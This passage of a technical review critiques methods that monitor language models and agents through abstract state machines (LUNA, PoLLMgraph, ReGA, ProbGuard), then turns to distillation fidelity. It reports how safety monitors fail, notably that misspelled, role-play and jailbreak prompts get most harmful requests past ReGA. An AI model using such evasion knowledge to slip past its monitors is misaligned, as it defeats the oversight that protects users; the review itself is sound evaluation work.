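The other six metrics evaluate the values that the abstract model assigns to its states or transitions. In the table, θᵢ is the semantics value at step i of a path. The target v is 1 for a normal text and 0 for an abnormal one.

| Metric | Formula | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Preciseness | mean of (actual semantics value − value expected from the abstract model) | High, according to the paper |
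| Semantics entropy | −Σ θᵢ log θᵢ, compared with a midpoint | Close to the midpoint |
| Instant value trend | smallest distance between θᵢ and v at any step | Low |
| n-gram value trend | smallest total distance between θᵢ and v over n consecutive steps | Low |
| n-gram derivative trend | absolute difference between the largest and smallest sum of the signs of change over n steps | High |
| Surprise | KL divergence between the probability of a good state and that probability when the next state is good | No stated direction |

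Preciseness should show whether the semantics values match the language model's actual behaviour. The formula measures error, so lower should be better, but Song and colleagues report that higher is better, presumably after reversing it. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. In the earlier example of an abstract state with a truth value of 0.7, the errors are +0.3 for the 70 hidden states from true answers and −0.7 for the 30 from false ones, so they average 0. The average of their absolute values is 0.42. Under the formula as written, an abstract model with only one state could therefore appear perfect without separating true answers from false ones.

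Semantics entropy has a different weakness. It is not an entropy in the usual sense, because the truth values along a path are not probabilities of alternative outcomes and do not add up to 1. Each term is 0 when the truth value is either 0 or 1, so a path through perfectly truthful states has the same semantics entropy as one through completely false states. Longer paths also tend to score higher, because the formula adds the terms instead of averaging them.

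For the value trends, suppose again that A, B and C have truth values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A true answer that follows A-C-C-C has an instant value trend of 0.1, the distance from A to the target of 1. An answer that follows A-A-A-A gets the same result, because only the best step counts. The n-gram version with n = 2 separates them, scoring the first path 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 and the second 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. It still ignores everything outside the best n consecutive steps, so a long answer can go badly wrong after two good steps without affecting its score.

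The derivative trend records only whether a value rises or falls, so an increase from 0.50 to 0.51 counts as much as one from 0.1 to 0.9. The final step of the calculation also seems to defeat its purpose. Song and colleagues treat a large difference between the largest and smallest sums as the sign of a "pure" trend, but this gives a perfectly steady trend the lowest possible score. If truth values rise at every step and n = 3, every stretch has a sum of 3, so the difference is 0. If they rise for three steps and then fall for three, the sums range from 3 to −3 and the difference is 6.

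Surprise has a similar problem, because its formula can score a predictable chain as more surprising than a random one. The paper uses a random chain as its reference point for great surprise and a chain that stays put 95% of the time for low surprise. However, when all moves are equally likely, knowing the next state does not change the probabilities for the current one, so the divergence is 0. In a chain with one good and one bad state, each with a 95% chance of leading to itself, knowing that the next state is good raises the probability that the current one is good from 0.50 to 0.95. The divergence from the first distribution to the second is then 0.83.

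### Trade-offs between construction choices

No construction choice improves all the metrics. Song and colleagues compared low, medium and high numbers of PCA components across ten combinations of task and language model. More components generally improved perplexity in nine of the ten and coverage in eight, while sensitivity and stationary distribution entropy became worse. The extra components preserve more information, but they also let small, irrelevant movements change the abstract state.

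Both kinds of clustering, K-means and Gaussian mixtures, usually did best or nearly best on coverage and succinctness. Grids did better on stationary distribution entropy in every task except TruthfulQA. K-means did better than mixtures on sensitivity, where lower is better, but the paper suggests that the mixtures' greater sensitivity could be useful if it picks up small changes that drastically alter the language model's output.

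Plain Markov chains matched or beat hidden Markov models on most of the state machine metrics. Stationary distribution entropy was the main exception.

These comparisons use ranks, so they do not show how large the improvements were. They also average over other settings, which can hide interactions between settings. In ReGA, Wei and colleagues varied the number of components and the number of abstract states together. Increasing the components from 8 to 16 lowered the AUROC for harmful prompts from 0.993 to 0.870 with 16 abstract states, but only from 0.998 to 0.987 with 64. Small differences may be luck, since five runs of K-means with the default settings gave results from 0.965 to 1.000 on the same language model, Vicuna, but the fall to 0.870 is well outside that range. A developer who tunes one setting at a time could therefore reject a number of components that would work well with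 more states.

### Correlations with detection

A metric is useful for choosing an abstract model only if it predicts how well that model detects failures. For each of the ten combinations of task and language model, Song and colleagues calculated the correlation between each metric and the AUROC across their 180 configurations. The table gives the lowest and highest of the ten Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two quantities follow a straight line. The last column shows whether calculating the metric requires known failures.

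| Metric | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation | Needs labelled failures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preciseness | 0.81 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Perplexity gap | −0.08 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Semantics entropy | −0.59 | 0.97 | For hallucination |
| Surprise | −0.23 | 0.88 | For hallucination |
| Derivative trend | −0.65 | 0.48 | For hallucination |
| Instant value trend | −0.57 | −0.03 | Yes |
| n-gram value trend | −0.75 | 0.60 | Yes |
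| Succinctness | −0.38 | 0.48 | No |
| Coverage | −0.33 | 0.42 | No |
| Sensitivity | −0.09 | 0.20 | No |
| Sink states | −0.20 | 0.64 | No |
| Stationary distribution entropy | −0.44 | 0.56 | No |

Only preciseness has a consistently strong relationship with detection. Perplexity comes next, with a positive correlation in nine of the ten cases. The instant value trend always correlates negatively, as expected given that smaller distances should be better, but most of its correlations are modest. The correlations for every other metric change sign between tasks.

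The researchers also calculated Kendall's τ and found broadly similar patterns. One of the published values, −1.23 for surprise, must be an error because τ cannot be lower than −1. The signs of the other correlations are hard to interpret because the paper does not specify whether it used the raw metrics or versions in which higher always means better. A positive correlation for succinctness could therefore mean either that more compression helps or that less does.

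Pooling all 180 configurations is also a problem because 135 of them are hidden Markov models, which generally did worse than the 45 plain Markov chains. A metric could correlate with AUROC because it separates the two types, yet be useless for choosing among the Markov chains, which are the models a developer would consider. Correlations within each type would show whether this happened, but the paper does not report them.

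### How labels enter the metrics

The strong correlation between preciseness and AUROC is much less informative than it looks. For hallucination, preciseness compares the abstract model's truth values with the truth labels of test answers, and AUROC compares averages of those truth values with the same kind of labels. Truth values that fit the labels well will therefore tend to separate true answers from false ones.

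In two cases, HumanEval and TruthfulQA on Llama2, both correlations round to 1.00. The 180 configurations form 16,110 pairs, and if τ rounds to 1.00, the two rankings disagree on at most about 40 of them. This suggests that preciseness is nearly a restatement of AUROC, which anyone with the labels to calculate preciseness can calculate directly.

The meaning of preciseness is less clear for OOD and adversarial inputs. For these, the semantics values are transition probabilities, and the appendix does not define the "actual" value to compare them with. If that value is 1 for normal texts and 0 for abnormal ones, as it is for the value trends, the same criticism applies.

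Perplexity also depends on labels because its score is a gap between normal and abnormal texts. It overlaps especially closely with detection for OOD and adversarial inputs. The detector averages the transition probabilities along a path, while the logarithm of perplexity is minus the average of their logarithms. Both the perplexity gap and the AUROC therefore measure how differently the chain scores normal and abnormal texts. The correlation between them was 0.90 for both kinds of input on Llama2 but only 0.46 for both on Alpaca, so the two measures are related but not interchangeable.

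Song and colleagues recommend ranking configurations by preciseness, semantics entropy, succinctness and perplexity together. For hallucination, this picked a configuration with the highest AUROC in five of six cases. In the sixth, TruthfulQA on Llama2, the chosen configuration had an AUROC of 0.65. Song and colleagues place it among the five best, but the AUROCs in their own list of the five best range from 0.68 to 0.69, and the average is 0.64. The five successes are not independent evidence, because the researchers chose the four metrics for their correlations with AUROC on these same tasks, and preciseness had already used the labels.

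### Choosing without labelled failures

Five of the twelve metrics (succinctness, coverage, sensitivity, sink states and stationary distribution entropy) need no labelled failures for any task, so a developer can calculate them as soon as the state machine is built. Across the ten cases, half of their 50 correlations with AUROC are weaker than 0.2 in either direction. Only two exceed 0.5, both for adversarial inputs on Llama2. None of the five metrics correlates with AUROC in the same direction in all ten cases, so a developer with a new task would not know whether to prefer a higher or lower value.

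For OOD and adversarial inputs, semantics entropy, surprise and the derivative trend can also be calculated without labelled failures, because transition probabilities come from normal texts alone, but these measures are no more dependable. Semantics entropy had a correlation of 0.79 for OOD inputs on Llama2 but −0.59 for adversarial inputs on Alpaca. A developer could also calculate the perplexity of normal texts alone, which would show whether the chain fits ordinary behaviour, but the published correlations are for the perplexity gap, not this simpler measure.

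Choosing a detector without labels is a problem in other settings too. *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) compared seven label-free strategies for choosing among 297 detectors on 39 datasets. Some strategies judged each detector separately, for instance by whether its scores formed two compact, well-separated groups. A detector that assigned scores of 0 or 1 at random would do very well on that test. None of the strategies that judged detectors separately chose significantly better ones than random selection did.

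Strategies based on agreement between detectors did better. They favour a detector whose ranking of the data resembles the others' rankings, on the assumption that good detectors agree. The best of them had an average precision-recall area of 0.404, compared with 0.342 for a random choice. But isolation forest, a fast standard detector, reached 0.399 with random settings, which was not significantly different from 0.404. Ma and colleagues conclude that training hundreds of detectors to choose one this way would not be worthwhile. They did not test abstract models, but LUNA's metrics also score each candidate separately, which was the less successful approach in their study.

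In image anomaly detection, *AUCp* (2026) found no strong correlation between detection performance and FID, a common measure of how realistic generated images look. Perplexity on normal texts has a similar problem, because a model can imitate ordinary data well and still be poor at recognising abnormal data.

Selection without ordinary labels can succeed in some settings. *How to pick the best anomaly detector?* (Hein, Kasieczka and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARGOS, a metric for choosing between detectors that look for signs of unknown particles in physics data. Selecting with ARGOS reliably gave the most sensitive detector and worked better than selecting with the usual training loss. ARGOS has a theoretical basis and was designed for a particular family of weakly supervised classifiers. LUNA's state machine metrics come from several earlier lines of work, and no comparable theory connects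 them to the detection of false answers or attacks.

The label-free metrics are still useful for finding faults. A large share of unseen states suggests that the training texts do not represent current inputs, and an unexpected number of sinks suggests that many states have too little data. A small set of labelled failures is more useful for choosing between working versions. Zhu and colleagues needed fewer than 100 labelled samples to attach truth information to their abstract models. With a set that small, however, the best-scoring of many versions may have scored best by luck, so the developer should compare only a few.

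## How well abstract models detect failures

Song and colleagues tested LUNA on three language models and seven datasets. They gave Alpaca-7b and Llama2-7b restyled film reviews, the altered texts in AdvGLUE++ and the questions in TruthfulQA. CodeLlama-13b wrote programs for HumanEval and MBPP and summarised Java code from CodeSearchNet and TL-CodeSum. For each of the ten pairings of dataset and language model, they built 180 abstract models with different settings, which took more than 6,300 hours of processor time in total.

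### LUNA's results

The researchers first used the Mann–Whitney test to check whether transition probabilities differed between normal and abnormal texts. Depending on the combination, 20% to 64% of the configurations showed a significant difference (p < 0.05). The published AUROCs cover only those configurations. The last column of the table gives an estimated mean AUROC for all 180 configurations, assuming that the others did no better than chance.

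| Task | Language model | Significant configurations | Mean AUROC of these | Best AUROC | Estimated mean of all 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD film reviews | Alpaca | 51% | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| OOD film reviews | Llama2 | 50% | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Adversarial texts | Alpaca | 51% | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Adversarial texts | Llama2 | 51% | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| TruthfulQA | Alpaca | 20% | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
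| TruthfulQA | Llama2 | 33% | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama | 64% | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| MBPP | CodeLlama | 49% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| CodeSearchNet | CodeLlama | 36% | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| TL-CodeSum | CodeLlama | 35% | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

The published means are higher than a developer should expect from an untested configuration. For Alpaca on TruthfulQA, the mean of 0.67 averages only one configuration in five. However, the estimates in the last column may be too low for hallucination. The significance test uses transition probabilities while the detector uses truth values, so a configuration can fail the test and still detect some false answers.

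The best AUROCs are too optimistic for a different reason. Song and colleagues found the best of the 180 configurations by looking at the test results. On HumanEval, the AUROCs of the significant configurations had a standard deviation of only 0.04, so the best one was about five standard deviations above the mean. HumanEval also has 164 problems, and building the abstract model uses up some of them, so the 0.90 was measured on few test cases.

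Settings that worked well for one language model often did not work well for another. The five best configurations in every combination were plain Markov chains, but they had little else in common. For adversarial texts, four of the five best configurations on Alpaca used grids with at least ten billion cells, while none of the five best on Llama2 used more than about 760,000. A developer would therefore have to repeat the search for each language model, using labelled failures.

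Song and colleagues attribute the weak OOD results on Alpaca to the small differences between the restyled reviews and the originals. That cannot be the whole explanation, because detection on the same reviews reached an AUROC of 0.85 with Llama2.

The p-values are also a poor guide to how well the method works. For each combination, the paper reports the p-value of one randomly picked configuration, and all ten are below 0.001. Given the shares in the table, ten independent picks would all be significant only about once in 6,000 attempts. If the researchers used the same configuration throughout, the chance of all ten being significant was still at most 20%.

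Some of the published figures conflict. The best AUROC for adversarial texts on Llama2 is 0.80 in two of the paper's tables but 0.85 in a third, for what appears to be the same configuration. Some of the configurations listed as best have 512 clusters, although none of the 180 settings has that number. These errors do not change the overall finding that a few configurations work well and most work poorly or not at all.

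### Labels on latent states

*Polling Hallucinations in Large Language Models via State Transition Dynamics* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) focuses on hallucination and gets better results with a hidden Markov model. Its method, PoLLMgraph, starts much like LUNA, with 1,024 PCA components, 250 abstract states and 100 latent states. For each answer in a set labelled true or false, the Viterbi algorithm then finds the sequence of latent states most likely to have produced the recorded path. Counting these states separately for true and false answers gives Pr(s | y), the probability of latent state s in an answer with truth label y.

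For a new answer with abstract states o₁ … oₙ, the probability of each label is proportional to

Pr(y) × Π Σ Pr(s | y) × Pr(oₜ | s)

where the product runs over the tokens t and the sum over the latent states s.

Suppose there are two latent states. The first state accounts for 60% of the tokens in false answers and 20% of those in true ones. The first state produces abstract state A 70% of the time, and the second produces A 10% of the time. The probability of A is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46 in a false answer and 0.22 in a true one. Each A in a path multiplies the odds that the answer is false by 2.09, and each other state multiplies them by 0.69. Starting from even odds, a path with two As and one other state has a 75% chance of belonging to a false answer.

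The order of the three states does not affect that result. To make the calculation manageable, Zhu and colleagues assume that each latent state depends only on the truth label, not on the previous latent state. Transitions still influence the fitting of the latent states, but the final score depends only on which abstract states occur and how often.

On four language models with 13 billion parameters, the hidden Markov versions had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.88 on TruthfulQA and 0.71 to 0.75 on HaluEval. The plain Markov versions reached only 0.64 to 0.73 on TruthfulQA, similar to LUNA's best results on that benchmark. As in LUNA, a fine-tuned GPT-3 model supplied the truth labels, so the scores measure agreement with that model's labels.

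Zhu and colleagues' examples suggest that the detector responds partly to unusual wording. It flagged true answers about eating watermelon seeds and about Napoleon's height, possibly because of rare word combinations, the researchers suggest. It accepted a fluent claim that the universe is made up of parallel universes, each with its own timeline. Users who ask about obscure subjects may therefore get more false alarms than these AUROCs suggest.

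### A narrower target

ReGA, by Wei and colleagues, detects only harmful content. They take 256 ordinary requests from the Alpaca instruction dataset and 64 harmful ones from AdvBench, each with and without a response. They record hidden states from the language model's middle layer, reduce them to eight PCA components and group the results into 32 abstract states.

The narrow target helps because PCA keeps the directions in which the data vary most. In a general collection of texts, those may reflect topic or style, but in a collection chosen to contrast safe and harmful requests, harm is likely to be one of the largest differences. Eight components can then be enough, and using so few dimensions and states leaves many more observations for each state and transition.

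ReGA gives each abstract state a safety score, the share of its recorded hidden states that come from safe inputs. It calculates transition probabilities from safe inputs only. To score an input, it adds the state scores and transition probabilities over the last few tokens, normally three. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, which uses five tokens, a request for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities passes through states with scores of 0.92, 0.92, 0.92, 0.12 and 0.12. The four transitions between them have probabilities of 0.88, 0.88, 0.01 and 0.00. The total is 4.8, below the threshold of 5.34, so ReGA flags the request. A request for tips on staying healthy scores 6.5.

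Across six language models with about 7 billion parameters, the average AUROC was 0.975 for prompts and 0.985 for whole conversations. Koala, an older chat model, was the weakest, at 0.890 and 0.925. The test items came from the same two collections as the training data, Alpaca and AdvBench, so the components may reflect other differences between them, such as how the requests were worded. Replacing AdvBench with another harmful collection, or Alpaca with real users' chats, barely lowered the AUROC on three of the language models, so the result is less likely to depend on this particular pair of datasets.

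ReGA's generality is limited because it needs examples of harm in advance and its states don't indicate whether an answer is true. A developer who also wants to detect hallucinations would need a second abstract model with its own contrasting examples, which would work only if a few components can capture truth as well as they capture harm.

### Models of an agent's visible behaviour

A chain built from an agent's visible actions needs no hidden states. In *ProbGuard*, experts choose the yes-or-no facts that define each state, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. The method adds one to the count of every physically possible transition, so those that were never recorded get a small probability instead of zero.

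The monitor calculates the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold θ. Suppose that at each step an agent has a 5% chance of reaching an unsafe state, a 20% chance of finishing safely and a 75% chance of staying where it is. Its probability of never reaching an unsafe state is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 0.80, so a monitor with θ = 0.9 would intervene and one with θ = 0.7 would not.

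The researchers tested this on simulated household tasks carried out by GPT-4o-mini, with 30 past runs for each task. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Reduction in unsafe runs | Reduction in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% | – | – |
| Halt, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 28% | 18% |
| Halt, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 47% | 31% |
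| Halt, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 87% | 66% |
| Halt, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 94% | 82% |
| Warn the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 65% | 20% |

Without the monitor, unsafe runs and completed tasks add up to 100%, which suggests that every run either was unsafe or completed its task. If so, the last two columns for the halting monitor are its detection rate and false positive rate. Together, the four thresholds imply an AUROC of only about 0.63. Halting the agent at θ = 0.9 prevents most unsafe runs mainly because it halts nearly every run.

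Warning the agent works much better than halting it. But at θ = 0.9, the halting results imply that the monitor intervenes in most runs that would have gone well, so the warning is close to a permanent reminder. A fair baseline would be an agent that receives the safety rule at every step, without any probabilistic model. The published results do not include this baseline, so they do not show how much of the benefit comes from the predictions.

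*ProbGuard* also covers Apollo, a driving system that is not a language model. At θ = 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms on safe drives, but its average warning time across seven dangerous scenarios ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds. At θ = 0.7, one warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but the monitor also flagged every safe drive.

*Automata from Agent Traces* describes a method that needs less expert input. It turns each step of an agent's run into a symbol, such as "search" or "edit". It then creates a starting state and one state for each symbol, so the current state records only the last action. Across twelve datasets, this produced automata with 7 to 43 states.

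Whether a run fits the automaton does not predict failure (the AUROC is about 0.50). The method instead records how often a run visits each state, the length of messages and frequency of errors in that state, and how surprising the transitions are. A conventional classifier trained on runs labelled as successes or failures uses these features to predict failure. Its AUROC was 0.94 on customer service tasks for a telecoms company, 0.80 on runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, and 0.70 on SWE-smith, a synthetic set of coding tasks.

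Predicting failure early is harder. A simple monitor that looks for repetitive behaviour flagged failing SWE-agent runs when they were on average 32% complete. Its F1 score was 0.904, slightly below the 0.914 that flagging every run would score, because 84.3% of the runs failed. Its precision of 85.9% and recall of 95.5% imply that it also flagged about 84% of the successful runs, so using it to stop runs early would end most of them.

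### Comparison with simple classifiers

An abstract model is worth building for detection only if it does better than a simple classifier with the same information, or offers something else that justifies a lower score. Song and colleagues did not compare LUNA with such a classifier. They argue that a direct comparison with SAPLMA, the small neural network that predicts truth from hidden states, is difficult because SAPLMA does not cover OOD or adversarial inputs. But SAPLMA does cover truthfulness, so they could have compared the two on TruthfulQA. A classifier could also monitor text during generation, which they count as an advantage of LUNA, by scoring each token's hidden state as it appears.

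Zhu and colleagues ran SAPLMA using the same labelled answers as for PoLLMgraph. Its AUROCs were 0.64 to 0.67 on TruthfulQA, about 0.2 below the hidden Markov versions of PoLLMgraph, and 0.62 to 0.65 on HaluEval, about 0.1 below. Zhu and colleagues credit these large differences to the information in the transitions. A simpler explanation may be that the classifier used the hidden state of one token, while PoLLMgraph combined evidence from every token in the answer. Since PoLLMgraph's final score ignores the order of the states, applying a classifier to every token and averaging the scores might do as well, but Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

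Wei and colleagues compared ReGA with a three-layer neural network trained on the same features and with their own version of a LUNA-style abstract model. They set two thresholds, one that gave the highest accuracy on the training data and one low enough to raise no false alarms on that data. The table gives averages over the six language models.

| | HarmBench requests detected, accuracy threshold | False alarms on real chats | HarmBench requests detected, low-alarm threshold | False alarms on real chats |
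|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReGA | 81% | 3% | 74% | 2% |
| Neural network | 56% | 1% | 28% | 0% |
| LUNA-style model | 21% | 13% | 2% | 5% |

ReGA detected far more harmful requests than the neural network, but it also raised more false alarms at each threshold. The fairest comparison in the table is between ReGA at its low-alarm threshold (74% detected, 2% false alarms) and the network at its accuracy threshold (56% detected, 1% false alarms). ReGA is probably better on average, but the size of its lead is uncertain without AUROCs for the network. On Mistral, at the accuracy threshold, the network detected more than ReGA (89% against 86%) and raised fewer false alarms (1% against 2%). The LUNA-style model did worse than guessing at the low-alarm threshold, where it flagged a larger share of ordinary chats than of harmful requests.

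ReGA also provides the best evidence that transitions can help. On the original test data, the average AUROC for prompts was 0.920 with state scores alone, 0.865 with transition probabilities alone, and 0.975 with both. ReGA is no faster than a classifier, since both take about 0.01 seconds per prompt. An abstract model shows where in a prompt the score dropped, which may help a developer investigate an alarm, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge that people may not be able to tell what a given state means.

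For agents, the gain over simple features is small. On SWE-agent, *Automata from Agent Traces* reports an AUROC of 0.799 with the automaton's features and 0.720 with basic statistics such as run length and counts of each action. When the researchers used the same type of classifier for both, the scores were closer, at 0.813 and 0.793. They also trained three types of neural network on seven datasets. The automaton's features gave a higher AUROC in 20 of the 21 comparisons, but by only 0.025 on average.

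Even this gain may come from extra information rather than from the automaton itself. The automaton's features include message lengths and error rates for each state, which the simpler set lacks. A state is just the last action, so one could calculate the error rate of "edit" steps without building a state machine.

*ProbGuard* compares its method with rule-based monitors but not with a classifier. *Automata from Agent Traces* tests that method on five datasets, where its average AUROC was 0.641, compared with 0.817 for the automaton's features. The researchers had no expert-chosen facts for these tasks and used the last action as the state, so the test is weak evidence of how well ProbGuard works as designed.

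### New data and new attacks

PoLLMgraph performs worse on unfamiliar data but remains useful. When Zhu and colleagues built it on HaluEval and tested it on TruthfulQA, its AUROC was 0.74 to 0.77 on two language models, compared with 0.85 to 0.88 when they used TruthfulQA for both. SAPLMA reached 0.62 in the same HaluEval-to-TruthfulQA test. Zhu and colleagues also built PoLLMgraph on TruthfulQA questions about subjects such as law and health, and tested it on other categories, such as misquotations and the paranormal. The AUROCs were mostly around 0.7. The highest published scores therefore depend partly on having labelled answers to similar questions.

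The agent monitors have been tested less in this way. Classifiers built on one language model's customer service runs predicted another model's failures with an average AUROC of 0.786, compared with 0.877 for the original model's failures. All these runs used the same tools and tasks. ProbGuard's household monitor learns a separate chain for each task, so a new task requires new recorded runs. A new domain also requires experts to choose new facts.

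ReGA transfers well to other collections of plainly worded harmful requests. At the low-alarm threshold, it detected 83% of them on average and wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary inputs across four datasets and 2% of real users' chats. If 1% of a service's prompts were harmful and the false-alarm rate were 2%, about 30% of alarms would be correct. That may be accurate enough to trigger a closer check, but not to refuse prompts automatically.

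The results are less even across kinds of harm. ReGA detected 72% of requests for hate speech and 76% of those on inappropriate topics, but only 47% of requests for help with crimes and 36% of requests for advice that a model is not qualified to give. The last category includes many requests that look much like ordinary questions, so a detector built on the contrast between AdvBench and Alpaca has little basis for distinguishing them from harmless requests.

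Disguised requests defeat ReGA most of the time. Wei and colleagues tested prompts reworded in technical terms, prompts with misspellings, appeals to authority or role-play, and the more elaborate jailbreaks in a collection called WildJailbreak:

| Harmful prompts detected | Accuracy threshold | Low-alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded (average of four datasets) | 87% | 83% |
| Technical terms | 40% | 32% |
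| Misspellings | 40% | 29% |
| Authority or role-play | 48% | 38% |
| WildJailbreak | 14% | 9% |

Wei and colleagues describe this as useful protection, but simply misspelling harmful prompts gets most of them past the monitor. The language model may still refuse some of these prompts. But they were all fixed prompts not designed to evade ReGA, so adaptive attacks would probably get past it more often.

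## Comparing a distilled student with its teacher

Two models with the same benchmark score can give different answers to many of the questions. If each answers 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, they can disagree on anywhere from 0 to 400, depending on how many errors they share. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) compared compressed models with their originals in 1,707 combinations of model and task, using models of 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. The median share of items on which the result changed was about five times the median change in accuracy. In a substantial minority of combinations, the two models had identical accuracy but still disagreed on individual items.

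### The retention assumption

Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, uses the name "retention assumption" for the step from equal scores to equal abilities. If T is the teacher, S the student, m the main metric and c another ability that matters in use, the assumption is that

m(S) ≈ m(T) implies c(S) ≈ c(T)

Wang argues that a student can match its teacher on everything it was trained to match and still differ elsewhere, because distillation is a "lossy projection". A full description of a model's behaviour would include its answers, its probabilities, the sources it cites and the requests it refuses. Distillation makes the student match only some of these, and only on the inputs used for training.

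The off-metric loss for an ability c is the average difference between teacher and student on inputs where that ability matters:

Δ_c = average of d_c(φ_c(T, x), φ_c(S, x)) over inputs x from D_c

Here D_c is the set of test inputs, φ_c is something observable that indicates the ability, and d_c measures the difference. For calibration, D_c might contain ambiguous questions and φ_c might be the model's confidence. Wang lists nine kinds of loss:

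| Kind of loss | What the main score may still show | What the student may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive distribution | The same top answer | The teacher's probabilities for other answers |
| Representation and relation | Similar outputs | Internal structure, such as insensitivity to irrelevant changes |
| Capability boundary | Average accuracy | Robustness to unfamiliar or hostile inputs, accuracy for subgroups |
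| Privacy and memorisation | Usefulness on the task | Protection against leaks of training data |
| Calibration and abstention | Right answers when it has to answer | Reliable confidence, knowing when not to answer |
| Process and stability | A right final answer | Self-checking, recovery from its own mistakes |
| Grounding | An answer that looks factual | Choice of evidence, accurate citations |
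| Safety boundary | A good overall safety score | Resistance to jailbreaks without refusing harmless requests |
| Rare cases and diversity | Common patterns | Unusual cases, minority classes |

Wang cites studies of each kind, so there is good evidence that these losses can occur. The evidence that distillation papers usually leave them out is weaker, because it comes from a checklist of 50 papers that Wang selected as representative rather than from a systematic survey.

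One objection is that some of a teacher's behaviour is not worth keeping, since a teacher may be biased, overconfident or too quick to refuse. The formula for Δ_c counts any difference as a loss, so a student that stops refusing harmless requests can have the same "loss" as one that starts refusing them. Wang accepts that some differences are improvements and asks developers to separate them from harmful losses. This requires an outside standard, such as correct answers.

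Another objection is that many abilities are hard to measure, especially if the teacher returns only text. Wang replies that an evaluator can still sample several answers, test refusals on borderline requests and compare the sources each model cites. These are imperfect substitutes because, for example, an explanation may not reveal how the model reached its answer. Wang therefore asks developers to name the relevant losses they could not measure, and accepts that a low-risk tool needs only a short account.

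### Measures of fidelity

Suppose a company distils a model that marks customer complaints as urgent or not urgent. Teacher and student are both right about 92% of ordinary complaints. The company then tests them on 1,000 complaints about products that it launched after collecting the training data:

| | Student right | Student wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher right | 700 | 80 | 780 |
| Teacher wrong | 30 | 190 | 220 |
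| Total | 730 | 270 | 1,000 |

The simplest measure of fidelity is answer agreement, the share of items on which both models give the same answer:

answer agreement = (1/n) × Σ [teacher's answer = student's answer]

The bracket is 1 if the two models' answers match and 0 if they don't. With only two possible labels, the models must give the same label whenever both are wrong. They therefore agree on the 700 examples both get right and the 190 both get wrong, which is 89% of the 1,000. With more possible labels, they could give different wrong answers on all 190, and agreement could be as low as 70%.

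Answer agreement is high for any two accurate models. Error agreement removes the items that both get right:

error agreement = items both get wrong / items at least one gets wrong

In the example, error agreement is 190 / 300 = 63%. If the errors were unrelated, the models would both be wrong on about 59 items, and error agreement would be about 14%. The higher figure does not prove that the student copied the teacher, because some complaints may be hard for any model.

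The third measure is the average KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities q to the student's probabilities p:

average divergence = (1/n) × Σ KL(qᵢ ‖ pᵢ)

Measuring the divergence between the student's and teacher's output probabilities shows changes in confidence that leave the answer the same. For generated text, an evaluator can average the divergence over the tokens of a fixed passage, but this requires the teacher's token probabilities and a shared vocabulary.

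The calibration gap is the student's expected calibration error minus the teacher's. The gap can be zero even when their confidence differs. For example, a teacher that is underconfident by 5 points and a student that is overconfident by 5 have the same calibration error. Evaluators should therefore also report whether each model is overconfident or underconfident.

### Why students fail to match their teachers

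In 2021, Stanton and colleagues showed that it is difficult to train a student to copy its teacher closely, even when the student is large enough to do so. A small digit classifier gave the same answer as its teacher on over 99% of test images. On a harder dataset with 100 image classes, the best student matched its teacher, a combination of five networks, on only 86%. Larger students, other designs and more training images made little difference.

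The main obstacle to matching the teacher was the training. In one experiment, the student had the same design as the teacher, so a perfect copy was possible. After 300 passes through the data, it agreed with the teacher on 79% of its own training images, and after 5,000 on only 83%. Agreement rose to nearly 100% when the student started from a mixture of 37.5% teacher weights and 62.5% random ones. With 25% teacher weights or less, training settled on a worse solution.

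In a control test, students of an independently trained teacher often agreed with the original teacher almost as much as its own students did. Much of the agreement therefore came from general competence. Fidelity was still useful, because among students of teachers made up of several networks, the one closest to its teacher was always the best calibrated, though not always the most accurate. Most of these experiments used image classifiers trained from scratch. Language model students usually start from pretrained weights, so the exact figures may not apply to them.

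### How uncertainty changes

A language model can give several different answers to the same question, but developers often train a student on only one of them. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (Cui and Pei, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of variation that result. Inter-student uncertainty, the variation between students distilled separately from the same teacher, should ideally be zero. Intra-student uncertainty, the variation among one student's answers, should match the variation among the teacher's answers.

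Cui and Pei distilled GPT-2 into DistilGPT2, a smaller model, using biomedical questions. In the first test, ten students started from the same weights and learned from single answers sampled from the teacher. The students' answers varied less than the teacher's. Cui and Pei attribute this to a student seeing only one answer to a question, so that it learns that answer and not the alternatives. The effect should be weaker when the training data contain many similar questions, because the sampled answers to them will together cover some of the teacher's range.

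In a second test, however, twenty students with identical starting weights and training answers varied negligibly more than the teacher. Classifiers of handwritten digits also kept roughly the teacher's uncertainty, although they learned only from its top labels. Training on single answers can therefore narrow a student's output, but doesn't always do so.

The starting weights had a clearer effect. Small random changes to DistilGPT2's weights before distillation made the students less similar to the teacher and to each other. A comparison based on one student may therefore reflect an unusually good or bad training run.

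Training the students on five teacher answers per question instead of one raised their average similarity to the reference answers from 0.319 to 0.353. Two refinements, one that averages the teacher's answers and one that also gives less weight to whichever model is more variable, raised it to 0.365. These gains are modest, and both models are tiny by current standards.

### MetaCompress and code models

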